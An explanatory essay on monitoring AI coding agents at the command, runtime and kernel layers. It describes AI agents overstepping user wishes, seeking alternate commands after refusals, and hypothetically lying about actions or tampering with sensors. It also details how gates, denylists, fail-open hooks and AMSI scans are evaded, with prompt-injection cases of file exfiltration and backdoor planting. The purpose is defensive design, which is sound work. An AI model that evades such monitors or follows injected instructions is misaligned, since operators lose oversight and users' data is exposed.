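# Where to place sensors when monitoring AI agents: the command, the runtime or the kernel

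## How an agent's decision becomes an action, and what a sensor must do

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out, whereas a chatbot replies with text. An agent asked to fix a bug opens the project's files, changes them, runs programs and reads the results before choosing its next step. Companies and individuals run such agents on computers that also hold source code, passwords and customer data, so whoever is responsible for those computers needs a record of what the agent did and preferably a way to stop it before it does harm.

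A sensor is a component that records what happens at one point in a system. Its position matters because an action passes through several pieces of software between the model and the machine, and each handles it in a different form. There are three main places to put a sensor. At the command layer, a monitor checks the text of a proposed command before anything runs. The runtime layer is inside a program that interprets instructions, either a script engine (such as the software that runs a Python file) or the ordinary program wrapped around the model. The kernel layer is the core of the operating system, which every local process must go through to use files, open network connections or start new processes.

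### From "run the tests" to system calls

Suppose a developer types "run the tests" into a coding agent. This is a routine request to run small programs that check whether a larger program still works.

The developer's request, "run the tests", goes first to the agent program, also called the harness. This is the conventional software around the model that sends prompts, runs tools and returns results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine. The agent program puts the request into a much longer prompt, with standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a description of its permissions, the current folder and the type of shell in use. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. For "run the tests", it will almost certainly request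 a tool call. In Codex, the shell tool's main fields are a command, a working directory and a time limit.

That tool call doesn't include the reason for it. The agent program holds the reason separately, in the developer's message, the conversation so far and an item for the model's reasoning. In Bolin's example, the reasoning item has a short readable summary and an encrypted body. OpenAI's server can decrypt the body, but the local program only stores it and sends it back. So even the agent program, which has more context than any other point on the path, can't read the model's full reasoning.

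Nothing on the computer has changed yet, and the command's effects are still partly undecided. The command may run a test script whose contents neither the model nor the agent program has read, or depend on settings that have no value until the next stage.

A shell, the program that turns a typed line into running programs, then takes over. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code, a shell splits the line into words, replaces variables with their current values, expands wildcards into file names, and interprets the symbols that chain programs together or redirect their output. The same line can therefore produce different actions in two folders. Once the shell has finished, the words no longer change. The developer's request isn't visible at this point, because the agent program passed on only the command.

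The shell then sends the kernel a request for a new process, meaning a running program with its own memory, and the new process sends a separate request to load the test program. The manual entry for the second request, Linux man-pages' *execve(2)*, calls it "highly misleading" to describe the call as executing a new process, because the call replaces the program inside an existing process, which keeps its number. A sensor that records only one of the two events misses either the creation of the process or the program it went on to run.

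The kernel receives a file path, a list of arguments and a list of named settings called the environment with each request to load a program. If the path leads to a script, the kernel reads the interpreter's name from the script's first line, starts that interpreter and passes it the script's path. An interpreter can itself be a script, and Linux follows such chains up to four levels. The kernel therefore records the interpreter as the running program and the tests as a file name among its arguments.

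The tests' behavior becomes visible inside the interpreter, which reads the files, loads any other code they refer to and runs the instructions one at a time, with real values in place of names. Code that a script assembles while it runs may never exist as a file. The tests may also start other programs, such as a compiler or a small web server, each in its own process. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a request to find and fix a bug in a login module can lead to reading files, compiling code and running tests, and no analysis of the request beforehand can determine which of these will happen.

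To open a file or reach the network, each of these processes must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux man-pages' *syscalls* defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". At this level, every detail is specific, down to the file and the process making the request, but there is almost no sign that a developer wanted to know whether the program still works.

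The output then returns to the agent program, which appends it to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

| Stage | Information present | Lost or still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Conversation, summary of reasoning, proposed tool call | Which programs and files the command will touch |
| Agent program | The same, plus folder, permissions and earlier results | What the shell will make of the text |
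| Shell | The command's final words | The user's request; the contents of any script |
| Interpreter | Code and values as they run | The user's request; what child processes do |
| Child processes | Program path, arguments, parent process | The reason for starting them |
| System calls | Exact file, address, process and user account | The purpose of the action |

### User mode, kernel mode and the process tree

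The hardware enforces one boundary on this path, between user mode and kernel mode. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that the processor on a Windows computer switches between the two according to the code it is running. Linux relies on the same division. Applications run in user mode, where each has a private range of memory, cannot reach the memory reserved for the operating system, and can crash without crashing other programs. All kernel-mode code shares a single range of memory, so a driver that writes to the wrong place can damage the operating system, and a driver that crashes stops the whole machine.

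The agent program, the shell, the interpreter and the tests all run in user mode, so they cannot ordinarily reach a sensor in the kernel. A sensor inside the interpreter is not protected from the interpreter, because the boundary separates processes from one another and from the kernel, not the parts of a single process. However, a fault in a kernel sensor is a fault in the operating system. According to TechTarget, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage disabled millions of Windows machines after security software malfunctioned in kernel mode.

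Every process has a number and also carries the number of the process that created it (Linux man-pages, *credentials(7)*). These numbers link processes into a tree, with the agent program near the top and the tests' compiler some way below. AgentSight, a system by Zheng and colleagues, uses this tree to separate an agent's activity from everything else on a busy computer. It follows each new process descended from the agent and discards events from all other processes before they leave the kernel. If the tests send a query to a database server that was already running, this method misses the server's reads and writes because the server is not a descendant of the agent.

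A process also normally keeps its user identity when it loads a new program. The main exception in the manual is a program file specially marked to run with its owner's rights. So unless somebody has set up a separate account or a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can touch), the tests can read whatever the developer can read. Each time a program asks to open a file, the kernel checks whether the user is allowed to open it, and the developer's private keys pass that check just as the test files do.

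### Where one layer ends and the next begins

The kernel layer begins where a process makes a system call. The boundary between the command and runtime layers is harder to draw because the agent program is involved in both.

A sensor's layer depends on what information it uses, not where its code runs. Claude Code, for example, lets users attach hooks, which are pieces of their own code that run at fixed moments in a session. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the proposed command as data and can block it. If that hook checks only the command's text, it belongs to the command layer, even though it runs as part of the agent program. A hook or log that records prompts, reasoning and tool results belongs to the runtime layer.

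The same rule applies to AgentSight, which uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. One half of AgentSight records system calls, so it belongs to the kernel layer. The other half attaches to the encryption library that the agent program uses and copies the model's prompts and replies in readable form. This half collects runtime information, although it uses a kernel facility to do so.

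"Runtime" can also mean either the script engine or the agent program, and sensors in the two places collect different information. A sensor in a script engine receives the decoded code of one script, but not the reason it was run. Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), through which Windows programs submit content to security software before running it, works at this point. The reason may be found in the conversation, which a sensor in the agent program can record, though it can't observe the script's inner workings.

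Zheng and colleagues call the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions the semantic gap. More generally, it is the distance between what a sensor records and what the recorded event means. In their example, an agent asked to tidy up some code reads a malicious web page and plants a backdoor in the code instead. A monitor in the agent program records a successful call to run a script, while a monitor in the kernel records a shell writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither is suspicious on its own, because the agent would have produced much the same entries while doing its job. Only someone who can match the two records has a chance of noticing that the file written has nothing to do with the task.

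### Four tests for a sensor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set an early standard that is still useful for judging such arrangements. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is authorised to do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

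Anderson thought the first requirement obvious, since a mechanism that someone can alter guarantees nothing. He explained the second by noting that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards as the monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, extends this to the operating system itself. The third requirement supports the other two, because people have no grounds for calling the system secure unless they can establish that the mechanism works correctly and runs every time.

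Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But this check was not always invoked, because programs had to call on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the check switched off. The operating system could itself be considered the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson pointed to penetration exercises that had already succeeded against it.

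Two of the four tests for a sensor on an AI agent follow directly.

A sensor has full coverage if every relevant action passes through it. Agents can produce the same effect by several routes, so an action can bypass the sensor without anyone noticing. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides; tools from outside servers must supply their own safeguards. Claude Code has a second tool that can start shell commands, and according to Anthropic's documentation, hooks on the main shell tool run for those commands too only from a certain version onward. By Anderson's reasoning, anything the sensor doesn't cover must be as trustworthy as the sensor itself.

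Tamper resistance is how hard it is for the watched party to silence or falsify the sensor. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply Anderson's model to agents almost part by part. The language model takes the place of the untrusted user, the agent program that of the kernel, and tools that of system calls. They examined four open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level at which they processed input. An operating system built that way would run its access checks at the same privilege level as the programs they are meant to restrict. The analogy is useful for finding such faults, but it can mislead in one respect. The processor's two modes protect a real kernel, while an agent program is an ordinary user-mode program and has only the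 protection that somebody has built around it.

Anderson's requirement of smallness determines how confident anyone can be that the other requirements are met, so it does not need a separate test. A short piece of code that records each new process can be inspected completely, unlike a second language model that reads the records and gives an opinion, as in AgentSight. It is therefore safer to keep the recording separate from the judging and to require proof only of the recording.

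The third test is fidelity, which means that the sensor's input matches what the computer will execute. A monitor can observe every action and be safe from interference, yet still misinterpret what it observes. In 1998, network intrusion detectors copied passing traffic and searched it for signs of attack. Ptacek and Newsham argued that year, in *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service*, that the traffic alone does not contain enough information to show what is happening on the machines that receive it. The detector has to infer how the receiving computer will interpret the data, and an attacker can look for traffic that the two will interpret differently. They tested four of the most popular products against three classes of attack and found every product vulnerable to all three.

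For agents, the nearest equivalent is a monitor that reads a command before the shell does. The monitor has the command's text, but what runs depends on how the shell interprets that text using variables, wildcards and the current folder. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in Claude Code. It calls the filter that matches hooks to shell commands "best-effort" and directs anyone who needs a firm rule to the separate permission system. When Claude Code cannot work out which commands a line contains, it runs the hook anyway.

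One way to deal with ambiguous input is to remove the ambiguity before the monitor reads it. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposed doing this for network traffic with a normalizer, a device that rewrites anything ambiguous before it reaches the monitor and the receiving machine, so that both work from the same data. The paper acknowledges that rewriting can interfere with how the two ends of a connection are meant to behave, and that the normalizer itself becomes a target for attack. Commands can be handled similarly. Claude Code can start a hook's own program without a shell, passing each argument exactly as written, and a tool designed this way would leave a text monitor much less to guess at. The other way is to move the sensor into the script engine or the kernel, where the command has already been interpreted and is no longer ambiguous.

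Moving the sensor closer to the system calls makes it do worse on the fourth test, meaning, which is whether anyone can interpret the recorded event. Anderson's monitor hardly needed this test, because it compared each request with a list that administrators had drawn up beforehand and didn't have to judge the user's purpose. No such list exists for "run the tests". A permission table can block the agent from a certain folder, but it can't specify which of the permitted files this task requires. The closest thing to a specification is the developer's instruction, which is at the opposite end of the path from the system calls. A low score on this test is called the semantic gap.

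### Recording an action and stopping it

Anderson's reference monitor blocks anything it has not authorised. Today it would be called a gate, a component that can stop an action before it takes effect. A sensor may feed a gate or only a log, and product descriptions that mention "monitoring" often don't make clear which.

Whether a monitor can block an action depends first on when it runs. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call can block it. A hook that runs afterwards can warn the model, but the tool has already run. AgentSight only observes. It links a model's reply to the system calls that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, then passes the assembled trace to a second model for analysis in the background. In one trial, an agent received hidden instructions to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, ending with the file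 leaving the machine, and condensed them to 37. The second model correctly identified an attack.

Whether that is too late depends on the action. A log that identifies an edited source file an hour later is still useful because a developer can restore an earlier version, but nobody can recall a password once it has reached someone else's server.

A gate also needs a rule for what happens when its sensor fails. Ptacek and Newsham's second complaint about network detectors was that they were "fail-open", meaning that traffic keeps flowing unwatched when the detector is knocked out. Hooks in Claude Code mostly fail open by default. If a hook crashes, or never starts because of a mistyped path, the action usually goes ahead. If a hook times out, the tool call moves on to the product's normal permission checks, and Anthropic warns, "don't count on a stalled hook to act as a gate". Recent versions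 have a setting that blocks the action when a hook fails. It is off by default, which is understandable because turning it on lets a broken script halt every command it was supposed to check. Operators who worry more about theft than about lost working hours will want it on.

### Mistakes, misled agents and hostile agents

How much each test matters depends on what has gone wrong with the agent, and there are three cases to keep apart.

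The mildest case is an honest mistake. Zheng and colleagues built a research agent that called a web search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error, and kept repeating the same call. The agent's stated reasons are sincere and its commands are what they appear to be, so a log inside the agent program is adequate evidence. Anderson observed that the makers of 1972 computers assumed a benign environment and designed their controls to protect against accidents.

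Prompt injection is different because the hostile party is neither the operator nor the agent. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. In the AgentSight trial with the stolen account file, the developer had asked the agent only to download and build a project. The project's introductory notes led to a web page with hidden text that presented the theft as a necessary step of the build. Pirch and colleagues trace the weakness to the agent's loop, in which the program keeps the user's request, the model's replies and every tool result in one running list of messages. All four agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. Written security instructions in the same list are of limited help, because only the model applies them and later text can override them.

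An outsider may have written the command to evade detection, so fidelity starts to matter. The agent's own records keep much of their value, because the hidden instruction arrived through a tool result and appears in the log of tool results. The deceived agent also has no reason of its own to conceal what it is doing.

That last assurance no longer holds when the agent works against its operator. The closest precedent is Anderson's "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who can write and run programs, and who may use them to alter or suspend the controls meant to restrain him. An agent with a shell has that kind of access from the start. It may explain its actions falsely, choose actions that the sensor will misinterpret, or be able to tamper with any sensor that runs with the agent's own privileges. A team worried only about mistakes could reasonably ignore tamper resistance, but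 a sensor without it can't be relied on against such an agent, even if it passes the other three tests.

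## Judging the text of a command before it runs

The first place to stop an agent's command is inside the agent program, just before the program sends the text to the shell. A gate there compares the command with a set of rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person to decide. The gate needs no kernel access, so developers can build it into a coding agent, and most well-known coding agents include one.

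### Three lists

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as three lists. A denylist blocks commands that the agent should never run, and an allowlist passes commands that are plainly harmless. Everything else goes to an evaluator, normally the user but in some products a language model. The paper calls this remainder the ask-list, although it consists mostly of commands that the other two lists don't mention.

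When rules conflict, refusal takes precedence. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for the same feature in Codex, describes three corresponding outcomes and says that Codex applies the most restrictive one when several rules match. In Codex, an allow rule removes the prompt and also lets the command run outside the sandbox.

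In both products the agent program, not the model, applies the rules. A malicious web page may cause the model to propose a forbidden command, but the command still matches the rule, so the program doesn't run it.

Chen and Lin argue that the denylist provides most of the protection in this scheme. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. If people approve nearly everything, the ask-list works almost like a second allowlist, leaving only the denylist to stop dangerous commands.

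### One effect, many commands

A rule that matches the text of a command can miss harmful commands, because an operating system ships hundreds of programs with overlapping abilities, and differently written commands can have the same effect on the machine. For example, somebody who wants to keep an agent from seeing a file of passwords can block the few programs that people normally use to display text, but many other programs also print a file's contents while doing a different job.

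Chen and Lin formalize this point. A deny rule is a yes-or-no test on a command and its arguments, and a denylist blocks a command if any of its rules matches. An operation is a change in the state of the machine, such as the deletion of a particular file. A denylist targets an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it, and fully blocks the operation only if it blocks every command on the machine that can perform it. A list that targets an operation without fully blocking it is incomplete for that operation. Operations that a list doesn't target don't count against it, since its author probably never meant to forbid them.

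One form can also have several effects. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching a public web address, which is normally acceptable but leaks information if the address contains confidential text. A stricter rule would block the harmless requests along with the leak.

### What 1,709 denylists left out

To find out how often this matters, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules in total, from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode (an open-source agent) and 136 for Codex. Most of them (1,629) came from little-known projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

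The study looked at seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. For each command on a reference machine, a language model read the documentation and proposed ways the command might perform one of these operations. A program then ran each proposal in a sandbox containing marked files and checked for the effect. For reading, the marker had to appear in the command's output. Failed proposals went back to the model with the error message, up to five times. Only demonstrated effects counted, so a wrong guess by the model could not become a finding. Chen and Lin ran the denylisted commands through the same procedure to establish what each list targeted, then compared the results. The whole run took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker could afford it just as easily.

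Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that targeted it were incomplete. The most popular projects had the lowest rates of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations, but the rate was at least 44.4% in every group of projects for every operation, and at least 46.2% for every agent's lists. Chen and Lin also found a gap in a professionally maintained list and reported it to Anthropic. The list is built into Claude Code and contains commands powerful enough to run arbitrary code, which Claude Code's auto mode always sends for review.

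They tested three explanations. The first was that authors miss commands they don't know. Less popular commands were more likely to be missed. The effect was clearest for reading, writing and creating files, and barely present for deletion.

The second explanation was that authors leave versatile commands off their lists because developers need them for other work. Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin treat this as confirmation. However, a command that can perform several operations has more chances to get past a list, whatever the list's author intended, so the figures fit the explanation but don't show that anyone left these commands off deliberately.

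They rejected the third explanation, that the relevant ability is easy to overlook in the missed commands because their main purpose is unrelated. Among commands whose short community-written help page mentions the operation, 40.1% were missing from a list, compared with 5.7% of the rest. Part of that difference is unsurprising, since a program whose summary mentions deleting files is more likely to be able to delete them. But it means that the people who wrote the lists could have found many of the missing commands in ordinary documentation.

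A complete blocklist would be impractical. The average list that targets reading would need another 217 commands to block it completely. Lists that target writing would need another 97 on average, those for creating 98 and those for deleting 54. Agents need some of those commands for everyday work, so a complete list would also stop them from doing a good part of the job.

The study covers only file operations, not commands that send data over the network. It used one reference machine with a standard installation of Debian Linux, and a developer's computer with more software would probably offer more routes. The model may also have overlooked commands, which is why Chen and Lin call their figures a lower bound. That is right for the number of missing commands, but the share of incomplete lists is less certain, because Chen and Lin inferred each list's targets from the commands it blocks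 without asking the people who wrote it. For example, they treat a list that blocks programming-language interpreters as targeting the various file operations an interpreter can perform, but its writer may have intended something narrower.

A command that the denylist misses doesn't necessarily run. It goes on to the allowlist and the evaluator, which provide the remaining protection. But a gap in the denylist can lead to damage even without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents by design look for another path after a refusal. With hundreds of unlisted commands available, an agent with no hostile instructions may arrive at one by trying the next way to finish its task.

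### Listing what is allowed

An allowlist has a safer default, because a command that nobody anticipated goes to the evaluator. Its usual weakness is overly broad entries. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter with any arguments. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, since an interpreter runs whatever code it receives.

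Narrow allowlist entries can fail too. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested the command gates of eight coding agents against a policy that allowed only familiar programs for inspecting files. Some of those programs have options that write files or start other programs. Li built 55 test cases from such options, and every gate let some through, from 9 in the strictest product to 47 in the loosest. The gates identified the programs correctly, but their rules covered too few of the arguments that change what those programs do.

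Rules about a command's arguments don't help when the command runs tests. A coding agent that can't run tests is of little use, so the test command belongs on almost any developer's allowlist, but its effects depend on files that the agent may have edited a minute earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, makes the same point about setup scripts: the command is short and looks routine, but allowing it lets anything inside the script run.

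### Reading a command as the shell will

One line of text can hold several commands, so a gate has to parse the line before applying any list. Claude Code splits a line at the symbols that join commands. The line passes without a prompt only if every part is allowed, but a deny rule applies if any part matches, including nested parts. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts for approval when it can't fully parse a command. Codex splits only simple chains of plain words. If the line has variables, wildcards or redirected output, Codex applies its rules to the whole line without interpreting them.

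Anthropic says a rule for a program covers the form in which Claude usually invokes it but "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Li compared how the gates interpret commands with what the commands do when they run. All eight products parse a command with their own parser, then pass the original text to a real shell, which parses it again. Li ran each input through the unmodified gate and, separately, through Bash in an isolated container, and counted a violation when the gate approved a command whose observed effects broke the policy. Some violations arose because the gate and the shell divided the line into different commands. In others, a permitted program did something forbidden because of its arguments. In one product, approval also switched off the sandbox that would have prevented the damage. The mismatch between a gate's interpretation and a command's effects is the same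 fidelity problem that Ptacek and Newsham found in network detectors.

Li then had two current models operate the real products, and forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations of product and model, 14 of them under configured restrictions. Li directly asked the models to run the test commands, so the trials show that these failures can happen but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

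Li's remedy is to interpret each command once instead of twice. A prototype, ShellPlan, translates the command into a structured plan, checks the plan and starts the programs in it directly, without a shell. It accepts a strict subset of shell syntax and, for 20 common utilities, only arguments that its specifications permit. Anything else goes to the evaluator. Handley and colleagues' normalizer uses the same idea. Li compared four arrangements across ten models. Nobody was present to approve doubtful commands, so those commands failed.

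| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Rules from an existing coding agent | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

Ordinary rules barely helped. ShellPlan stopped everything harmful, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most. This loss was mainly among four smaller models that coped badly with refusals; the six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 harmless tasks. ShellPlan would also be strict in daily use. On records of real agent sessions, it accepted 75% of read-only steps in one collection and none in another, where every command began by changing folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

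The zero also needs qualification. Li's threat model excludes information theft, so an approved program that reads a private file outside the project doesn't count as an attack. And when Li's policy permitted test runs, 44 of the 398 approved commands in the first collection had effects that the policy prohibited, and all 44 were test runs.

### Asking a person

Commands that the lists don't decide go to an evaluator, which until recently was the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original default was to ask before every file write and shell command. People who face dozens of such prompts a day stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. By Anthropic's more recent figures, users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

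A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have shifted their attention from individual commands to the overall course of the work. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

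In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model-based judge in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

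Anthropic published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default, and the testers had no code or data of their own at stake. A developer protecting a production database would probably do better than 13.6%. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because they applied equally to early and late prompts.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A user who sees only the command has to predict its effect from the text, as a program would, but people lose patience and often lack the shell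 knowledge that can be built into a program.

Impatient users can also grant permissions that outlast the command they are approving. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of 16 people, found that only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. In Claude Code, the equivalent choice for a shell command saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. Sandboxes reduce the burden of review somewhat, since a confined command needs less scrutiny, but they don't help anyone judge the commands that still need review.

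### Asking a model

A language model is slower than a rule and, given only the text of a command, not especially accurate. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of gate on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. A set of 22 plain text patterns caught 17% of the dangerous commands and blocked no harmless ones. A general-purpose model that judged every command caught 67% of the dangerous commands and blocked 11% of the harmless ones. A model built for content safety caught 82% but blocked 46% of the harmless commands, which would make an agent nearly unusable.

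Their own system, CARE, uses a model only for doubtful cases. It first rewrites the command into a standard form, undoing common disguises. (AMSI deals with disguise by inspecting a script after the script engine has decoded it.) CARE then adds up four weighted scores, for the command's structure, the type of action, the files it touches and its resemblance to known attacks. It allows commands that score below a lower threshold and blocks those above an upper one. A model judges those in between, unless the rules already give strong grounds for refusal.

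CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous commands, with 0.9% false alarms and an average delay of about 2 milliseconds. Only 23 of the 549 commands reached the judge model. It improved the result by clearing three harmless commands, but it caught no dangerous ones that the rules had missed. In a separate test on 600 attack commands written by a model, 37% got past the version without the judge and succeeded in a test container.

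CARE doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't distinguish a deletion the user asked for from one the agent chose on its own. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages along with the proposed tool calls, so it draws on the runtime layer as well as the command's text.

Read-only tools skip the judge, and so do file edits inside the project folder, because version control makes them easy to review. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the check. The judge assesses the remaining actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or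 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the judge so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds the results of earlier tool calls, because injected instructions arrive through them. When Anthropic tried including both, the judge performed worse on overstepping actions. But without them, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

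In Anthropic's first published tests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because that last sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

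Later results vary with the type of case. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In prompt injection trials by another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the judge, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models without it.

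Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far worse result. Across 128 deliberately ambiguous system administration scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, many of which were edits to project files that the judge does not check. The two sets of figures are compatible because most of the misses Anthropic found also involved ambiguous consent, and a test made up entirely of such cases should produce many more.

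Many users now depend on the quality of this judge. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, so unless users choose another mode, a model makes most of the decisions a person used to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

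### Prempti and the limits of a declared call

An operator can also add a third-party gate, such as Prempti, an experimental tool from the developers of Falco, an open-source system for detecting suspicious activity on servers. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, Prempti intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask. In monitor mode it only logs what the rules match, and CNCF recommends starting there to learn what an agent normally accesses. In guardrails mode it enforces the verdicts.

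Prempti shows the strengths of the command layer. It refuses an action before there is anything to undo. Matching a rule takes very little time; the rule-based checks by Li and by Liu and colleagues both ran in a few milliseconds or less. People can also read the rules and the refusals. A rule can forbid the agent to touch the folder with the cloud credentials, and the refusal gives the reason in terms that both the developer and the agent can use. For an honest mistake, such a refusal may be enough.

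Prempti is weaker against a hostile agent. It runs as an ordinary user-mode service without administrator rights, which makes it easy to install but also easier for the agent to tamper with. Its default rules check the text of tool calls for attempts to disable the agent's sandbox or plant new hooks, but such an attempt can be written in many ways.

Prempti's main limitation, which its makers acknowledge, is that it intercepts tool calls "as declared by the agent", not the system calls that follow. If an agent writes a program, compiles it and runs it, the log will contain the commands that compiled and started the program, but nothing the program does after that. To monitor that later activity, the makers refer users to Falco's sensors in the kernel.

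## Inspection inside the script engine: the record of AMSI

When an agent runs a script, a gate that reads the command gets little more than the script's name, but the script engine must have the whole text in a form it can run. Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which dates from 2015, lets the engine submit that code for a scan before running it. Attackers have tried to get round the scan for more than ten years, so AMSI's history is good evidence of how a runtime sensor holds up against deliberate evasion.

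### Disguised text and plain code

Microsoft's *Advances in Scripting Security and Protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* (2015) presented AMSI as part of a response to attacks that used PowerShell, the command shell and scripting language that comes with Windows. Administrators manage whole networks with PowerShell, and intruders find it just as convenient. Antivirus products were poor at stopping these attacks because they mostly inspected files, and the text of a script is easy to disguise. For *PowerPeeler* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million malicious PowerShell samples, and they report that almost all malicious scripts are now disguised in some way.

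Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes the contest between malware writers and antivirus vendors that AMSI was meant to end. At first, antivirus products recognized a malicious script by a telltale phrase in the file. Malware writers split the phrase into pieces that the script joined as it ran, so vendors made their products imitate the joining. The writers then encoded the text, and vendors added decoding. When the writers began scrambling the text with their own algorithms, most products could no longer unscramble it, and vendors fell back on detecting the scrambling itself. That fails when the unscrambling code is so simple that ordinary scripts contain it too, or when the script stays in memory and never becomes a file.

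A product that imitates a scripting language may interpret a script differently from the real engine, the same problem that network detectors had in 1998. Getting the code from the engine removes much of the guesswork, because even if a script is obfuscated in many layers, its author must eventually give the engine something it can execute.

### How a scan works

AMSI connects a host, which is any program that submits content, with a provider, the part of a security product that checks it. PowerShell handles code in units called script blocks. *Hijacking .NET to Defend PowerShell* (2017) explains that the engine submits a block's text when it is ready to compile the block, before any of it runs. If a script decodes a hidden second script and runs it, the provider therefore receives the decoded text before the second script runs.

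Windows passes the text to the provider with the host's name and the path of the source file, which is blank if the text exists only in memory. The provider checks the text against its maker's knowledge of malicious code and returns a result. According to Astle and Graeber's *Better know a data source*, the result can be that the content is known to be good, the provider detected nothing, the content is malicious, or an administrator's policy blocks it. PowerShell then compiles the script or refuses it. When the first script passes the decoded second script to the engine, the engine submits that too.

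The provider may itself act on content it flags as malicious, but otherwise the host controls the response. AMSI is therefore a sensor that becomes a gate only if the host acts on the verdict.

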